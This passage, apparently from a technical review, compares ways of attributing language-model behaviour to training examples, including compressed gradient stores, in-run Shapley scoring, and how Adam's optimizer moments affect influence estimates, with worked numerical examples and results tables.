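LoGra and LoRIF save storage but score lower than EK-FAC, the uncompressed method, whose own score was far from perfect. With the most storage, LoGra scored about a fifth lower than EK-FAC and LoRIF an eighth lower. With the least, both scored around two-thirds lower.

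For larger models, Li and colleagues measured whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the queried text more likely. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, LoRIF came close to LoGra with a twentieth of the storage (81 GiB against 1,639 GiB). With 647 GiB, LoRIF raised the probability 1.8 times as much as LoGra did. They also built a store for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and a 70-billion-parameter model. A single extra step is a much easier test than retraining, so these results mainly show that the method can run on models this large.

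### One bit per number

Heo, Rosser and Kim save space by storing each number less precisely. Their method, EOGP, works on one layer at a time:

1. Rescale the gradient using EK-FAC's curvature, and keep the coordinates along the directions where the curvature is largest.
2. Among those directions, find the combinations that capture the most of the rescaled training gradients, and discard the rest.
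3. Store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus one number for their average size.

For a new query, EOGP applies the first two steps to the query's gradient but leaves its coordinates at full precision. Suppose an example's coordinates are $(0.5,-1.5,1)$ and the query's are $(2,-1,1)$. Their inner product is 3.5. The stored record keeps only the example's signs $(+,-,+)$ and their average size, 1, so the estimated inner product is $2+1+1=4$. In the same space, one-bit storage holds sixteen times as many coordinates as half precision. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the benefit of the extra coordinates outweighed the loss of precision.

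For a model with 32 billion parameters, EOGP stores 115.6 KB per example, about 540,000 times less than the 62.4 GB uncompressed gradient. On GPT-2, which Heo and colleagues could retrain, EOGP achieved a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra or LoRIF did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of K-FAC using full gradients, which take 162 MB per example.

The larger models could not be retrained, so the test for them was how well each method reproduced EK-FAC's ranking. On GPT-2, versions that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Agreement is therefore a sensible guide to how much the compression loses, but any mistake in EK-FAC's ranking would carry over.

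The figure per example also leaves out the matrices for the second step, which all examples share. These take about 1 GB for each layer of the 32-billion-parameter model. At 258 bytes per layer, a record of 115.6 KB covers 448 layers, so the matrices take roughly 450 GB, as much as the records of nearly 4 million examples. For pretraining, the records take up most of the space. Records for 5.5 billion texts would need about 640 terabytes, which is within reach of a company that can train such a model.

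### Recording during training or in a later pass

With compression, you still have to compute every gradient at least once. LoGra and LoRIF normally do this in a separate pass over the data after training, even though the training run has already computed $a$ and $g$ for every example, just before combining them into a batch gradient.

Traceprop captures them at that moment. It projects both lists, multiplies them and stores the result, and it builds K-FAC's curvature matrices from the same projected lists. Nautiyal measured how much this slowed down fine-tuning, in which only small added matrices were trainable:

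| Software | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| LogIX, random projection, during training | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| LogIX, default settings, with a separate curvature pass | 147.9% | not run |

Traceprop's advantage shrank from about four times to about two and a half times with the larger model. The two models also used different number formats, so the table doesn't give a reliable trend. It also doesn't cover full pretraining, which updates far more weights.

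On a tiny transformer, Traceprop was about as accurate as LogIX despite its speed. Their LDS scores were 0.641 and 0.639, a difference well within the uncertainty. But Nautiyal's tests on harder problems gave null results. When Pythia-160M learned to classify film reviews by sentiment, no method scored above about 0.07, and noise from retraining made the methods indistinguishable. For finding mislabelled examples, self-influence did no better than the length of the gradient, which needs no store. Comparing the model's internal activations worked better than any of the gradient methods for finding examples with a planted trigger.

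A record made during training contains each example's gradient at the step that used it, while a later pass computes every gradient at the final parameters. Nautiyal compared the two in a single paired run and found similar quality, so there is little evidence yet that gradients recorded during training improve an estimate that otherwise works like an influence function.

Records made during training matter more to methods that use the timing of each training example, such as data value embedding. For Pythia-410M and 1% of the Pile, Wang and colleagues' records took up 171 GB, about the same as LoGra's 170 GB. The calculation after training then needed less than 1 GB of processor memory, compared with 64 GB for LoGra's pass through the model. TracIn also needs the query's gradient at every step, so if the query is chosen after training, records of the training gradients can't replace the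 checkpoints.

### Capturing gradients from an existing training program

Adding such records to a large training program used to require changing its code. With dattri-LLM, the user puts the existing training command inside a short wrapper, and hooks on the chosen layers copy the factors during each backward pass. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with the standard Hugging Face trainer, a reinforcement learning library and the trainer used for the OLMo models. It also works when training is spread across several processors.

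The software stores every gradient with a fingerprint of the example's content and the training step that used the example. Researchers can then look up an example regardless of how the data were shuffled, and distinguish two uses of the same text. In tests, the software processed examples an average of 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors.

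Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 short texts and measured the effect of leaving out one text and repeating the run. AdamW-influence, which is computed from recorded gradients and moments, had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects. MAGIC had a correlation of 0.833 and took longer. Recorded gradients and moments can apparently be used instead of replaying the run, at least when it has only 16 steps.

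The compression method limits what researchers can later calculate from the stored gradients. For example, AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a different number. Suppose those numbers are 3 and 1, and a projection stores only the sum of the two entries. The gradients $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are then both stored as 4. After AdamW's scaling they become $(1,1)$ and $(0.33,3)$, with sums of 2 and 3.33, so researchers can't recover the scaled sum from the 4 alone.

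Liu and colleagues avoid this by scaling the gradient before they store it, or by storing a random subset of its entries without mixing them. Keeping 8,192 entries per layer gave better estimates than keeping 512, but scoring took two to three times as long. A developer who saves only random projections effectively can't use methods that account for AdamW, even if the optimizer states become available later.

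### Scoring examples without storing them

If the query is known before training starts, the program can score each example immediately and discard its gradient. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. An example's Shapley value is the change in the result when it joins the examples before it, averaged over every possible order of the examples.

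The rule is one way to divide a batch's effect on the loss among its members, a problem that Pruthi and colleagues left open. In the first worked example of a training step, the query's loss was $\theta^2$ and the parameter started at 1. One training example moved the parameter by −0.2 and the other by +0.1, and together they lowered the loss by 0.19. The one that moved it by −0.2 changes the loss by −0.36 if it is applied first and by −0.40 if it is applied second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.38. The other's Shapley value is +0.19, and the two values add up to exactly the batch's effect of −0.19.

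For a real batch there are far too many orders to try. In-Run Data Shapley therefore treats the query's loss as a straight line over one step. The order then makes no difference, and an example's value reduces to the inner product of its gradient with the query's, times the learning rate. This is TracIn's first-order score at every step of the run, with no need to save the parameters. The method works as follows:

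1. Run the query through the model alongside the training batch.
2. Compare each example's factors with the query's, as in the calculation that gave $4\times2=8$, and add up the results over all layers.
3. Add the score to the example's running total, and discard the factors.

On GPT-2, the straight-line approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at a step, and a version that also uses the Hessian was within 4%. With enough memory, the straight-line version runs as fast as ordinary training. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied it to the Pile, about 16% of the texts had negative values, and a model trained without those texts learned faster.

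Like TracIn, the method does not account for how later training steps change an example's effect. Answering a query chosen after training also requires replaying training from saved checkpoints, which cancels much of the saving. The method therefore best suits a developer who knows before training what to monitor, such as the loss on a fixed set of test questions.

The formula also assumes SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the example's gradient with the update Adam would make from it, holding the moments from the previous step fixed. Adam's division normally prevents the use of factors, so the paper uses a linear approximation to it around the previous second moment. On GPT-2, training with this version ran at 95% of normal speed and needed almost no extra memory. Computing each example's Adam update separately cut the speed to 28%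 of normal and took two and a half times the memory.

Within a single Adam run, the new formula's scores correlated at 0.999 with each example's measured effect on the query's loss after one step, while the SGD formula's scores correlated at 0.84. The faster approximation of the new formula correlated at 0.98 with the full version. Ding and colleagues emphasize a much lower figure of 0.11 for SGD scores, but it appears to come from comparing separate SGD and Adam runs, so it also reflects the two models' different training paths.

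Another experiment tested whether the scores could find the source of a rewritten passage among about 1,000 training texts, using a small model with 82 million parameters. For close paraphrases, a keyword search did best, giving the source an average rank between 1 and 2, compared with 7 for the Adam version of the scores and 150 for the SGD version. When the query shared only its topic with the source, the Adam version did best, with an average rank of 69, compared with 233 for the SGD version and 328 for the keyword search.

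## Does attribution need the optimizer state?

In-Run Data Shapley needed a separate formula for Adam because Adam's update can point in a different direction from the gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, and an example's gradient is 1 for both. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both by 0.1. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of its second moment. Suppose that root is 2 for the first parameter, which has had large gradients, and 0.5 for the second, which has had small ones. The gradient (1, 1) then becomes (0.5, 2), so the second parameter moves four times as far as the first.

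Adam's rescaling of gradients, which researchers call preconditioning, can reverse the sign of an example's score. Suppose an example's gradient is (1, 1) and Adam rescales it to (0.5, 2). For a query with gradient (3, −1), the inner product with (1, 1) is 2, so a step of SGD on the example should lower the query's loss. The inner product with (0.5, 2) is −0.5, so Adam's step should raise it.

### How long an example stays in the moments

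Adam also spreads an example's effect over many steps. With the default $\beta_1$ of 0.9, a new gradient enters the first moment with a weight of 0.1, and every later step multiplies that weight by 0.9. The squared gradient enters the second moment with a weight of 0.001, which shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

| Steps later | Weight in the first moment | Share of its push already applied | Weight in the second moment |
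|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 69% | 0.00099 |
| 24 | 0.008 | 93% | 0.00098 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 99.5% | 0.00095 |

An example's push here means the parameter movement its own gradient causes directly, excluding any effect on later gradients. Right after a step, only a tenth of that movement has reached the parameters, and the rest is still in the optimizer's first moment.

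### Why removal is not subtraction

Under SGD, removing an example from a batch changes the update by exactly that example's share of the gradient. The same is true of AdamW's first moment, but AdamW divides the first moment by the square root of the second, which depends on the square of the batch gradient.

Suppose every batch in a long run has an average gradient of 1. Both moments are then 1, and each step moves the parameter by the learning rate. One batch consists of two examples with gradients 1.2 and 0.8. If we remove the second example and still divide by two, that batch's gradient falls to 0.6, which has two effects:

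- The first moment falls by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This gap shrinks by 10% per step, so over the following steps the parameter moves less by a total of 0.4 times the learning rate.
- The second moment falls by 0.001 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.00064, and its root by half as much. Each later update is therefore slightly larger. This gap shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so over several thousand steps the parameter regains 0.32 times the learning rate.

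Subtracting the example's gradient predicts a change of 0.4, but the eventual change is only about 0.08. Over 50 steps, the second effect, which comes from the change in the denominator, would be only 0.016. Because that change rescales the numerator, the effect is also weaker in a noisy run, where successive batch gradients partly cancel and the first moment is small.

### AdamW-influence

Deng and colleagues follow both effects through the rest of the run. SGD-influence tracks a gap in the parameters alone, whereas their AdamW-influence tracks gaps in the parameters and both moments. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the gradient of $z$ that we remove at step $s$, so that $\alpha=0$ is the original run and $\alpha=1$ is the full removal. A dot marks the rate at which a quantity changes with $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$. At step $s$, with $g_z$ for the gradient of $z$:

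$$\dot m_s=-(1-\beta_1)\frac{g_z}{|B_s|}\qquad\qquad \dot v_s=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\frac{g_z}{|B_s|}$$

The factor $2g_s$ comes from differentiating the square of the batch gradient. From then on the two runs use the same batches, and their gradients differ only because their parameters do, by $H_t\dot\theta_t$:

$$\dot m_t=\dot m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\big(H_t\dot\theta_t-\dot m_{t-1}\big)\qquad\qquad \dot v_t=\dot v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\big(2g_t H_t\dot\theta_t-\dot v_{t-1}\big)$$

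At every step from $s$ onwards, the changes in the moments then change the parameters. Leaving out $\varepsilon$ and the correction for starting at zero:

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{\dot m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}-\frac{m_t\,\dot v_t}{2\,v_t^{3/2}}\right)$$

In the example with steady gradients, the first term in the brackets gives a loss of 0.4 and the second a gain of 0.4, so the estimated net effect is zero. The true effect was a loss of 0.08, which the formula misses because it uses a linear approximation of the square.

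As in data value embedding, the calculation runs backwards and replaces each Hessian with products of per-example gradients. One pass scores every training example, but the running matrix is three times as wide, so memory and computation roughly triple. For a batch of 32, storing both moments alongside the per-example and batch gradients increases storage by about 6%. Anyone who has every batch gradient from the start of the run can also recompute the moments.

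Deng and colleagues sort the errors of such methods into three kinds:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained, for instance in the optimizer, the batches or the learning rates.
- Algorithmic errors come from approximations, mainly from treating the response to a removal as a straight line.
- System errors come from rounding and from processors that don't repeat a calculation exactly.

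A training log gives the correct batches and learning rates, so the main remaining configuration error came from the optimizer. On a small digit classifier, this error made up a larger share of the total error at lower learning rates and towards the end of the run, where the straight-line error was small.

The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects of removing an example from one training step. All the models were trained with AdamW.

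| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
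| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for the optimizer helped in every row and about doubled the correlation for both language models, but it didn't make the estimates good at high learning rates. The largest relative improvement, sixfold, was for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, where the better method still predicted almost nothing. The runs were also very short. GPT-2 trained for 48 steps on 512 texts. In a version with longer texts, doubling the number of texts lowered the correlation at a learning rate of 0.00005 from 0.787 to 0.471.

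For models trained with SGD, the result reversed. On the multilayer perceptron at a learning rate of 0.0001, SGD-influence reached 0.939 and AdamW-influence only 0.447. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, since a formula that was better in general would have scored higher in both cases.

Matching the attribution method to the optimizer also mattered for choosing data. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on a sample of Tulu 3, keeping half of each batch, and measured perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better) on a multilingual question-answering test. Selecting data during training gave a perplexity of 1.886 with AdamW-influence and 2.029 with SGD-influence. Scoring the data after a complete run and then retraining gave 1.957 with AdamW-influence and 2.152 with TracIn. Selecting with AdamW-influence during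 training did best in all four variants of the experiment, although in one it beat SGD-influence by only 0.013. These comparisons were between attribution methods, so they don't show how much any of them improved on random selection.

### LESS: the update Adam would make

Two years earlier, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, had used Adam's moments in a simpler way. They wanted to pick fine-tuning examples that would improve a particular skill, given a handful of questions that tested it. LESS works as follows:

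1. Fine-tune the model for four passes on a random 5% of the data, and save the parameters and both moments after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make if the next batch contained only the candidate example.
3. Compress the update to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
4. Take its cosine similarity with the gradient of the test questions, add up the results over the checkpoints with the learning rates as weights, and keep the top 5% of examples.

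With $m$ and $v$ for the saved moments, and leaving out the same corrections as before, the update in step 2 is:

$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z)}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z)^2}}$$

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the Adam update that LESS computes for each candidate as a preconditioned gradient, but the update also contains the saved first moment. That part of the numerator is the same for every candidate, so it does little to distinguish them. The second moment affects the comparison more because it changes the direction of each candidate's gradient. LESS considers only the next update and doesn't trace its effect through later steps.

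On Llama 2 7B, the selected 5% gave an average score of 49.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random 5%. Most of this improvement did not depend on Adam's moments. In a separate comparison that used all the data in step 1, Xia and colleagues varied only the scoring formula:

| Scoring formula | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.0 |
| Sign of the gradient | 47.8 |
| Plain gradient | 49.7 |
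| Adam update | 50.5 |

Using Adam's moments added 0.8 points to the 3.7 gained with plain gradients. On one of the three benchmarks, plain gradients scored slightly higher. Scores in the main experiments varied by about half a point between seeds, so the advantage of the Adam formula is plausible but not well established.

Xia and colleagues also tried skipping the first step and scoring examples with the released Llama 2 model. They had to use plain gradients because the model's developers had not published the optimizer state from pretraining. The average score fell to 46.2, barely above random selection. Both the different model and the different formula could have contributed to the drop, but the table above suggests that the formula contributed less.

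The moments don't have to come from the model that will be trained on the data. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples chosen with Llama 2's gradients and moments. It averaged 59.4, the same as with examples chosen using its own gradients and moments, and 2.3 points above random selection. An approximate optimizer state from a related model can therefore be enough for choosing data. Deng and colleagues had a stricter requirement because they were trying to predict what happened in one particular run.

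### TrackStar: the second moment as curvature

LESS uses the second moment to imitate an Adam step, but TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), treats it as the curvature for each parameter, as an influence function would. TrackStar divides the gradients of both the training example and the query by the root of the second moment, so each term of their inner product is divided by the second moment itself. If the roots for two parameters were 2 and 0.5, LESS would multiply their terms by 0.5 and 2, and TrackStar would multiply them by 0.25 and 4.

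TrackStar then compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature again using a matrix computed from the compressed gradients, and scales the result to length 1. The matrix also includes gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of anything the queries share, such as the wording of a question template.

Chang and colleagues tested each correction on a model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and scored the results in two ways. The first score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. The second is the average change in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a retrieved sentence.

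| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Cosine | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Cosine, second moment | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Cosine, curvature matrix | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Cosine, both | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |

Scaling to length 1 made the largest difference. The second moment and the curvature matrix each helped further, but using both was hardly better than using the matrix alone. The curvature matrix, which anyone with the weights and data can compute, could therefore replace the optimizer state here. This was true even though the extra training step kept the settings from pretraining, which should have favoured a correction taken from the optimizer.

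Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. TrackStar's choices even raised it more than sentences known to state the fact. The same pattern held when Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages in the model's pretraining data, which required storing 87 terabytes of gradients.

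For moderately common facts, only about 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. When the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have predicted the city from his name. For a prompt about another person's native language, the top passage mentioned that the person was born in Amsterdam.

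Some of the passages were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac. The test also measures the effect of one extra step at the end of training. A sentence that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect by then, so a small change in probability doesn't show that the sentence was unimportant during training. Still, stating a fact and influencing an answer became more closely aligned as models grew and trained for longer.

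### Optimizers other than Adam

If the best score always imitated the optimizer, each optimizer would need its own formula. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) tested this for pretraining in *OptiSelect*. At each step they drew twice as many texts as they needed and transformed each text's gradient roughly as the optimizer would. They then favoured texts whose transformed gradients matched the gradient of a set of test questions and didn't duplicate the rest of the batch.

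They compared five optimizers. AdamW and AdEMAMix, which adds a slower first moment, both divide by the root of the second moment. Sophia divides by a separate estimate of curvature. Lion uses only the sign of each entry in a mixture of past and present gradients, and Muon makes a layer's update equally large in all its independent directions. The table shows how much selection lowered the loss on the test tasks after an equal number of updates:

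| Optimizer | 124 million parameters | 720 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Fan and colleagues say the differences arise from how far apart the candidates' scores are. Suppose Lion's stored average is 1, with a weight of 0.9. The sign of $0.9+0.1g$ is then positive for any gradient $g$ above −9, so candidates with gradients of 3 and −3 get the same score, even though these gradients alone would move the parameter in opposite directions. Dividing by the second moment keeps the difference between such gradients and enlarges it for parameters that usually have small gradients.

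Matching the formula to the optimizer did not always give the best data selection. For models trained with Muon, selecting data with AdamW's formula or plain gradients worked better than using Muon's formula. AdamW's formula did work best for models trained with AdamW, which agrees with the data-selection results of Deng and colleagues, who also trained with AdamW. The Muon result suggests that a formula can be useful for choosing data even if it describes the wrong update. But Fan and colleagues used an approximation of Muon's formula that takes less compute, and the exact formula might have given a different result.

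When training with AdamW, selecting texts with the formulas for Sophia or Lion barely improved on training without selection, so a poor choice of rescaling can waste the extra computation. Each result comes from a single seed. Selection also requires processing twice as many texts as are used for training, and it did worse than ordinary training for all five optimizers when both processed the same number of texts.

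### Can the second moment stand in for curvature?

TrackStar's use of the second moment relies on a connection to the Fisher information matrix. For one parameter, the Fisher is the average squared gradient when we draw the labels from the model's own predictions, as K-FAC does to estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, set out how the second moment differs from it:

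| Quantity | Labels | Order of operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | Drawn from the model | Square each example's gradient, then average | Current |
| Empirical Fisher | From the data | Square each example's gradient, then average | Current |
| Second moment | From the data | Average over the batch, then square | Those of roughly the last thousand steps or more |

The labels matter whenever the model's predictions don't match the data. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its gradient is −0.1 if the label is "yes" and 0.9 if it is "no". The true Fisher is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If every label in the data is "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.01. The two agree if 90% of the labels are "yes".

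Whether the gradients are squared before or after averaging matters more in large batches. When the labels are sampled from the model, the examples' gradients average to zero, and the squared batch gradient times the batch size equals the Fisher on average. With real labels, the average usually isn't zero. Suppose the examples' gradients have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The empirical Fisher is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. With a batch of 1,000, the rescaled second moment is 1,000 × 0.01 + 0.09 = 10.09, so it mostly measures the average gradient and contains little information about curvature. This error disappears as training converges and the average gradient approaches zero.

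Li, Dangel and colleagues tested whether the differences matter in practice. They ran six experiments that use the Fisher to judge how important each parameter is, including merging models, removing parameters and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. The second moment did about as well as the empirical Fisher in all six and better than methods that used neither. Computing the Fisher took between a few seconds and 14 hours, while loading the second moment took less than a second.

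The second moment's pattern across parameters was more reliable than its size. In the learning experiment on photographs, accuracy was 75.96% with the empirical Fisher, 75.30% with a rescaled second moment, and 61.53% with the second moment without rescaling. An influence function with damping is also sensitive to scale, because the effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the size of the curvature.

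None of the six experiments involved attribution, and they compared the second moment with the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher. They also used a single number for each parameter, which ignores how parameters interact. In the earlier example, where two parameters affect the output only through their sum, the second moment is equally large for both. It gives no sign that the loss stays flat when one parameter increases and the other decreases by the same amount. The second moment is therefore least informative in the directions where an example can move the parameters furthest. It is a reasonable way to rescale gradients before a search, but a poor substitute for the curvature matrix when predicting the result of retraining.

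### Two experiments that exchange optimizer states

Two experiments copied parts of Adam's state from one training run to another to find out what each part does. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026), the first moment carried the effect of data that was no longer in use. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, 2026), the second moment determined how a model responded to new data, and the first made almost no difference.

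Xu studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that doesn't mention it. Xu trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers generated by a model that preferred owls, and another copy on numbers from a neutral model. Both copies then trained on the same data, which included no numbers from the owl model. Copying only the optimizer's first moment from the owl run into the neutral run left the neutral model's outputs unchanged at first, but its parameters drifted away from their original path as training continued. Copying the parameters and the first moment together reproduced the owl run's final behaviour almost exactly, while copying the parameters and the second moment reproduced it less closely.

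In one run, Xu traced the effect of a brief burst of owl data after 24 steps and attributed 89.9% of it to the first moment, 10.6% to the parameters and −0.5% to the second moment. The decay of the first moment alone gives nearly the same split. Right after an example's step, a tenth of its push is in the parameters and the rest is in the first moment. After 24 more steps, that initial tenth accounts for about 11% of the movement so far, and the push carried by the first moment accounts for about 89%.

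The stored difference's effect on behaviour depended on the training that followed. Under three continuations that Xu designed for the purpose, the same difference lowered the model's preference for owls in one, raised it by the same amount in another, and left it almost unchanged in the third. The optimizer state alone therefore isn't enough to determine an example's effect on the final model.

Takahashi used much smaller networks, which had to reconstruct two signals from noisy measurements. One group learned to favour a signal because it saw that signal more clearly, and the other because errors on that signal counted for more. Takahashi adjusted the training until both groups reconstructed the signals about equally well, then trained them for ten steps in conditions that favoured the other signal. The first group shifted its preference further. The table shows the difference between the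 groups' shifts, averaged over 40 seeds:

| Adam's state before the ten steps | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Each group keeps its own | 0.197 |
| First moments exchanged | 0.198 |
| Second moments exchanged | −0.127 |
| Both moments reset | 0.010 |

The first group's second moments added up to 56% of the second group's, so Adam took larger steps for the first group. Its second moments were small mainly because the gradients for the two signals pointed in opposite directions and cancelled before Adam squared them. The squared batch gradient therefore didn't reflect how large the separate gradients were.

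These findings are compatible because the moments do different jobs. The first moment adds a push of its own, and the second moment scales every later push. Suppose a parameter has a first moment of 0 and a second moment whose root is 1, and treat the second moment as fixed for ten steps. If the new gradients are all 1, the parameter moves by 4.14 times the learning rate. Two changes to the initial state have these effects:

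| Initial state | Movement with new gradients of 1 | Movement with new gradients of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.14 | 0 |
| First moment raised to 0.02 | 4.26 | 0.12 |
| Root of the second moment halved | 8.28 | 0 |

Xu's two runs differed only by a faint signal in otherwise similar data. Their second moments were probably almost the same, while their first moments pointed in slightly different directions. Takahashi's groups had received gradients of different sizes for 500 steps before a strong new signal swamped any difference in the first moment. When Takahashi lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.9, which shortens the second moment's memory, exchanging the second moments no longer reversed the result, as we would expect if that long memory were responsible. Even with the usual 0.999, the difference between the groups had almost vanished after 500 steps of the new training.

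A missing first moment affects attribution mostly for examples from the few dozen steps before a checkpoint, since AdamW has already applied nearly all of the direct contribution from earlier examples' gradients. The second moment affects the size of every example's update, but it changes slowly, so a copy saved some hundred steps away may suffice. Deng and colleagues used both moments from every step, so their results don't show how much accuracy would drop if the moments were saved less often.

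## What released optimizer states would let researchers study

Researchers can now use a real pretraining run to test how much accuracy attribution loses when Adam's moments come from occasional checkpoints. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains the full training state of a one-billion-parameter language model, including both moments, at 154 points in its training. Anyone can resume training from one of these checkpoints with different data and measure the effect.

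### What developers have released

Pythia-1B is one of a set of models that EleutherAI trained for research. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each size has one version trained on the Pile and another trained on the Pile without duplicates. According to *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI's model card for the smallest size, all the sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, over 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. EleutherAI also published the training code, the data in its shuffled order and a script that lists the contents of any batch.

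Most of the public Pythia checkpoints contain only weights. According to a March 2025 copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI offers optimizer states for the final step and asks researchers to email for the rest. It didn't post them all because the files are large and it expected little demand. A newer release provides the missing optimizer states for one model, Pythia-1B.

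EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* retrains five of the smaller models with nine other random seeds. It includes the training data for each seed, as well as versions of the 160-million-parameter model in which only the data order or only the starting weights differ. The collection lists no optimizer states.

| Release | Saved weights | Order of the data | Saved moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 154 steps | Public | All 154 steps |
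| Other Pythia models | 154 steps | Public | Final step, others by email (as of March 2025) |
| PolyPythias | 154 steps | Public for every seed | None listed |
| Original OLMo 7B | Many steps | Public | Many steps, with a reported loading problem |

The last row is the first large model from the research institute Ai2, whose checkpoints had separate files for the weights, the optimizer and the state of the training program. rahuln (2025), a user who wanted to continue training from them, reported in *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)* that the files didn't seem to work with Ai2's training code. Users of later models may have similar trouble, since the documentation for *OLMo-core*, Ai2's newer training program, warns that the configuration files for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models work only with the older one. Ai2 also published the data, code and logs for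 Olmo 3, and its *OLMo* provides OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps.

A published file is only useful if it loads and matches the other files. Researchers can check this quickly for Pythia-1B. After the first training step, the first moment is $(1-\beta_1)$ times the gradient of the first batch, with any gradient clipping applied. A researcher can compute that gradient at the starting weights and compare the result with the saved moment. This should take about half a minute on an H100, and a match would confirm the weights, the data order and the moments together.

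*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) proposes ranking model releases in three classes by how complete they are and how freely others may use them. It criticizes most developers for publishing only the architecture and final parameters, and asks them to release everything produced during development, up to the standards of open science. By that principle, a complete release of a model trained with Adam should include the optimizer states, because nobody can properly resume training partway through without them.

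### Scoring Pythia's data without the moments

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used only public weights and data to compare examples across a whole training run without choosing a query. Their score measures how far an example's update moves the model towards its final parameters.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the parameters at step $t$, $\Delta_z$ the part of it due to example $z$, and $\theta_T$ the final parameters. The example's contribution is:

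$$\text{Cont}(z)=2\,\Delta_z^{\top}(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\Delta_z^{\top}\Delta_t$$

The contributions of a batch's examples add up to the reduction in the squared distance to $\theta_T$. Computing these contributions exactly requires the parameters at every step, so Nishida and colleagues approximate $\theta_t$ with the last checkpoint before the step and $\Delta_t$ with the movement between neighbouring checkpoints.

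They applied the score to 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000. Hardly any examples moved the model away from its final parameters until about step 70,000, but 8% to 10% did near the end. Texts about literature were more prominent among the top contributors early in training, and texts about science and computing later. The shift from literature to science was broadly similar across model sizes and seeds.

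The weak point is $\Delta_z$. Nishida and colleagues set it to the learning rate times the example's gradient, as in SGD, although all of these models were trained with Adam. They acknowledge the mismatch and say an exact version would need the optimizer states.

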